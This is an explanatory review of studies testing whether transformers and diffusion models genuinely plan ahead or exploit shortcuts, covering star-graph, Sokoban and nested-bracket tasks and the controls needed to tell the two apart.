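Discrete diffusion models start with every position of the answer blank and fill in one or more at a time, in any order. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared them with left-to-right next-token models built on the same transformer. Both learned to solve star graphs, but the diffusion models needed far fewer examples, and their advantage grew with the size of the graph.

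To find out why, the team trained both kinds of model on three variants of the task.

| Variant | What the model has to write | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The path in reverse, from goal to start | Single steps, with no fork to decide |
| $\ell$th-order | Only the first point after the start | Look-ahead over the whole branch, with no later points to fill in first |
| Hinted | The usual path, with the first point supplied | Copying along the branch after the decision |

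The diffusion models lost their advantage when they had to output the first point without filling in the rest of the path, and also when next-token models could write the path backwards. In each variant, the two kinds of model needed about the same number of examples, so the diffusion models weren't better at look-ahead.

The order in which the diffusion models filled in the path is consistent with this. They started at the goal and worked back, so each point was one step from a point they had already filled in. On two branches of nineteen steps, their average accuracy per point was over 99 percent when they filled in one or two points at a time, 76 percent with four, and 36 percent with eight. With eight, they got only about 4 percent of the middle points right.

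Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models found a shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. The models do find the correct path, and they work backwards, settling the later points before the first one. But they write each step into the answer, so no single forward pass has to look far ahead. Whether working backwards is a shortcut depends on what the task was meant to test, and it is one if the aim is to detect look-ahead inside a forward pass.

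The team then built graphs with forks at both ends, so that working backwards was no longer easy. But the path had to pass through a given middle point, and there were no forks on the way out from it. The diffusion models started there and worked outwards in both directions, so making the task harder at the goal had only moved the easy starting point to the middle. Any rule that fills the easiest blank first would adapt in this way, and it might fail on a graph with no easy place to begin.

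A second study, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), also found that diffusion models solve star graphs on which models trained with next-token prediction do no better than guessing, but the diffusion models' training was unstable.

The slower next-token models may have learned more look-ahead than the diffusion models. Their accuracy jumped once when the diffusion models solved the task and again after a long plateau. Their internal states also encoded how far each point was from the start, while those of the diffusion models hardly did. This is what one would expect if the next-token models first learned single steps and later combined them.

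The models that learned the task needed up to 50 million different graphs, and training had to score their predictions of the connection list as well as the path. Models scored only on the path failed even with 50 million graphs, so more data alone did not overcome the Clever Hans cheat. It's unclear why learning to predict a random list of connections helps.

### Sokoban with more room or more boxes

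In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in language models that play Sokoban. They fine-tuned two models on six-by-six levels with one box. In the table, "Answers" means training on 3,981 positions, each with the correct next move from a search program. "Reasoning" means training on written reasoning that leads to the move, produced by another language model that had already learned the game by reinforcement learning.

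In some versions, the prompts also changed the names of the four moves from one example to the next. The last column shows success on test prompts whose move names were absent from training, across three sets of names.

| Model and training | 6×6, one box | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes | Renamed moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 98% | 64% | 35% | 19% | 0% |
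| Qwen, answers, varied names | 91% | 53% | 33% | 9% | 84–92% |
| Qwen, reasoning | 100% | 53% | 57% | 28% | 22–80% |
| Qwen, reasoning, varied names | 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 97–100% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 90% | 34% | 36% | 10% | 55–76% |
| Llama, answers | 92% | 53% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama, answers, varied names | 91% | 47% | 18% | 12% | 85–91% |
| Llama, reasoning | 99% | 60% | 58% | 24% | 21–43% |
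| Llama, reasoning, varied names | 99% | 67% | 58% | 30% | 95–99% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 43% | 18% | 5% | 2% | 10–28% |

The zeros in the last column appear because the models trained on answers had learned to ignore the instructions. When the prompt told them to write numbers but the game still accepted only "up", "down", "left" and "right", they solved at least 90 percent of the levels. Varying the names of the moves removed this shortcut almost completely.

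It didn't help with harder levels, where five of the six scores for models trained on answers fell slightly. A network can rely on several shortcuts at once, and removing one tells us little about the rest. Lin and colleagues read the poor scores as a sign of shortcuts, but they didn't test for a particular one. The models may instead have had no further shortcut and been unable to do enough computation before each move.

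Training on written reasoning usually transferred better than training on answers alone, especially to levels with two boxes. The exception was Qwen on the larger grid, which scored 53 percent after training on reasoning and 64 percent after training on answers alone. But the reasoning came from a model that was already good at Sokoban, and it gave the trained models many more forward passes before each move. The team also picked each model's best checkpoint by its scores on the test variants, so all the figures are probably somewhat high. The experiment compares how well each kind of training transfers to harder puzzles, but it doesn't test the effect of harder training, because every model trained on the same small levels.

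In the graph experiments of Cheng and Zhang, by contrast, the network that wrote out its reasoning did worst on deeper puzzles. The form of the reasoning may explain the difference. Their network wrote a proof that began at the start of the path, so it had to choose the first step in one forward pass, as in the star-graph task. A Sokoban model can write about several moves before choosing one. Lin's models were also pretrained on a large amount of other text, while Cheng and Zhang's started from random weights.

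### Training at a single size and depth

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) tested transfer to other lengths separately from transfer to other structures. Its transformers have about a million weights and read strings of nested brackets. In one task, the network writes the opening brackets on the way to the deepest point. For `([{}])()`, the answer is `([{`. In the other task, it finds the largest group of neighbouring brackets with nothing inside them. Neither task involves choosing between plans, so they can show how a network generalizes but not whether it searches.

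In one set of experiments, every training string had the same number of bracket pairs and the same depth, or the same largest group size. The table shows average accuracy on new strings of the same kind and on strings that differed in one respect.

| Task | Pairs in training | Depth or group size in training | Same kind | Other lengths | Other depths or group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest point | 32 | 16 | 99.8% | 34.9% | 0.0% |
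| Deepest point | 64 | 32 | 99.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Deepest point | 128 | 64 | 98.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | 32 | 8 | 99.7% | 62.6% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | 64 | 16 | 99.8% | 91.1% | 0.2% |
| Largest group | 128 | 32 | 99.7% | 50.1% | 0.0% |

Training on longer and deeper strings did not make the networks more general. They probably scored zero at other depths because they had learned to write a fixed number of brackets. If every training string has depth 16, every correct answer has exactly 16 brackets, and a network that always writes 16 will be wrong at every other depth. Raising the training depth to 64 only changes the fixed number to 64. Training has to include several depths to remove this cue.

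Accuracy on the deepest-point task was between 81 and 99 percent when the test depths fell between those in training, but only 51 percent when they were above the training range. Writing out intermediate steps, in which the network removed irrelevant brackets one by one, raised the 51 percent to 67 percent. When the test depths were below the training range, the written steps lowered accuracy from 40 to 22 percent, because shallower strings, although easier, need more rounds of removal than any in training.

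### Evidence against a shortcut

To test whether a network uses a shortcut, it is better to change either the cue or the answer while keeping the other fixed than to measure the network's score on harder puzzles. Neither a high nor a low score would settle the question.

Cheng and Zhang used both kinds of test. They had designed their graphs so that no superficial feature would reveal the answer, but the method they adapted for generating graphs still produced the differences in connection counts that three of their networks exploited. Puzzle designers can't rule out every cue in advance, so they need these tests to look for the ones that trained networks have found.

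For the network that had to answer from its fed-back states alone, they also identified the components its answers mainly depend on. They removed components one at a time as long as the rest gave nearly the same answers, which left eight out of twenty. On other graphs, all deeper than those in training, these eight agreed with the full network 90.9 percent of the time, while eight components chosen at random agreed 55.8 percent, little better than chance. The eight also reproduced the timing described earlier, in which a copied state changes the answer only once the computation has reached the altered connection. A shortcut that counts connections would not produce that timing, since the altered graphs had the same number of connections at every point.

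Probes need similar controls, especially if they are meant to show that a network considers options it doesn't choose. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read the continuation of an unchosen path from a language model's internal state. In one early design, a probe could identify the option the model had chosen and get the answer by elimination. To prevent this, Sion built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the representations of the options stayed the same and only the unchosen continuation changed. A probe that relies only on the choice and those representations can be right in at most one world of each pair. The probe was right 52.1 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. Sion notes that the model may still represent alternatives that this probe didn't find.

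Sokoban researchers could build pairs of levels from the two-box level in the introduction, identical except for the side door that makes the greedy push harmless. An agent that looks ahead should change its first push when the door is present, while one that follows the rule "keep the mouth of the corridor clear" should make the same push in both levels. Researchers could then vary how far ahead the agent has to look, without changing the area around the box, by lengthening the passage behind the door and blocking its far end in half of the levels.
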